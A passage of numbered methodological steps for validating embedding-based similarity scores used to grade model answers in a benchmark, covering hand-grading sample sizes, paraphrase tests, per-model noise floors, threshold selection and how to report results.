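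3. Grade a sample of answers by hand, with two people grading some of the same answers. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* describes how human graders calibrate on sample answers, revise the criteria when unexpected ones appear and compare borderline cases, and the same routine works here. The sample must be large enough for the errors that matter. With 100 wrong answers, a measured false-positive rate of 10% has a margin of about 6 points either way, and with 25 it has a margin of about 12. These numbers apply to each model separately if the designer wants to know whether the errors favour one of them.

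4. Add paraphrases and reversals to the graded sample, matched for word overlap so that wording does not stand in for meaning. Ryan and colleagues define two measures that suit this step. Sensitivity is the share of answers whose score falls when someone makes them worse, and stability is 1 minus the average change in score when someone rewrites them without changing their quality. Both are necessary, because a metric that gives every answer the same score has perfect stability and no sensitivity.

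5. Measure a separate noise floor for each model, using the same settings as the real scoring. Rescaling with a published baseline is not a substitute. In the data of Krishnappa and colleagues, rescaled BERTScore still gave random pairs 0.08 to 0.18 when the program kept the best match among a question's many replies. When it averaged over the replies, random pairs scored between about −0.02 and 0.03.

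6. Fix the encoder, pooling method and any text placed before the input, then choose thresholds on one part of the graded sample and measure the errors on another, with questions by other writers and answers from at least one new model. If the cosines of right and wrong answers fall within a few hundredths of each other, no threshold will be stable, and the designer should change the encoder or drop the score.

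7. Run all the models, read the answers on which the scores disagree and grade a random sample of those on which they agree. Weight each sampled answer by the number it stands for. New synonyms and missing references found at this stage go into the lists, after which the program has to rescore every model, including those that ran earlier.

8. Report each score separately for each model, with its threshold, noise floor, false-positive and false-negative rates and a confidence interval for the differences between models. If the benchmark needs a single ranking, state the combining rule and show how the ranking changes under each score alone. Publish the encoder's name and version with the results.
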